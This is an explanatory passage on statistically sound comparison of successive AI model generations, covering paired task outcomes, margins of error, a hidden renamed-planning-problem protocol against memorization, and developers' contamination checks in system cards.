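| Tasks solved by | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 40 |
| Only the older model | 4 | 20 |
| Only the newer model | 16 | 32 |
| Neither | 44 | 28 |
| 95% margin on the 10-point gain | 7.1 points | 11.6 points |

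Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which model is better. Two comparisons can have the same overall scores but differ in how many of these tasks they include. In the first case, the newer model wins 16 of 20 such tasks. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. In the second case, it wins 32 of 52, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 13% of the time. Only the first case is good evidence of improvement.

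Repeated runs reduce the error further, but only the part that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, not the part that comes from an unlucky choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a simple comparison to be significant, 8 points for a paired one, and 2 to 4 points for a paired one that averages many runs.

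These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Fifty versions of one word problem give much less information than 50 separate problems. Miller found that accounting for related questions can triple the standard error.

### A protocol for two generations

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model handles unfamiliar planning problems better than its predecessor. The tester generates 600 new problems and writes each one twice, once with ordinary names and once with random strings. The ordinary versions are familiar controls that show whether the new model is simply better at planning. A conventional planner confirms that every problem has a solution short enough for both models to write out.

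The tester keeps all 600 problems hidden until the tests are over. Since a developer may have trained on renamed planning problems, the tester also includes a smaller set disguised in a way that no public test has used. Both models attempt every version four times without tools and with the same token limit. In a separate comparison, each model uses its best settings and tools. The tester counts unfinished attempts as failures but also reports how many there were. People also solve a sample of both versions, which shows how much harder the random strings make the problems.

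The results might look like this:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Newer model | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| People | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The newer model gains 20 points on the unfamiliar versions and 12 on the familiar ones, so the gap shrinks by 8 points. But the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error rates grows from 2.5 to 3.75. The tester therefore has to choose the measure, the budget, the number of runs and the rules for excluding problems before seeing the results. Anand's audit similarly fixed four hypotheses in advance and reported that three held and one failed.

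Showing that the gap has shrunk takes more problems than showing that accuracy has risen, because the change in the gap combines the errors of four scores. With 120 problems and one run each, the 20-point gain would have a margin of error of about 12 points if the results were independent. The 8-point change in the gap would have a margin of about 15 points, or nearly 7 with 600 problems. Pairing results by problem and repeating runs should reduce these margins.

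### Which checks are in use

Developers now run some of these checks themselves. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an outside summary of the card, Anthropic used Claude to compare each SWE-bench solution with the original fix and estimate the likelihood that the model had memorized it. *Section 6*, another part of that summary, reports that Mythos Preview kept its lead no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect tasks. This method could miss cases where the model had memorized what the hidden tests require but wrote code that differed from the original fix. Anthropic also altered questions from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, and Mythos Preview scored 85.1% on the altered questions and 83.2% on the originals. That is evidence against memorization, unless the altered questions were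 easier. Anthropic left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult replacements were hard to make.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies the alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model. It also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Outside testers do more to control the conditions. Artificial Analysis lists the cost and time of its tests beside the scores. On its main index, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $6.24 and took 19.2 minutes per task. Others, including ARC Prize and Dekoninck et al., use hidden or newly written problems. Srivastava et al. also run each evaluation three times.

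No published comparison of successive generations seems to use the whole protocol. Corrêa and colleagues come closest with their planning tests, but they compare the models with a conventional planner instead of with people.
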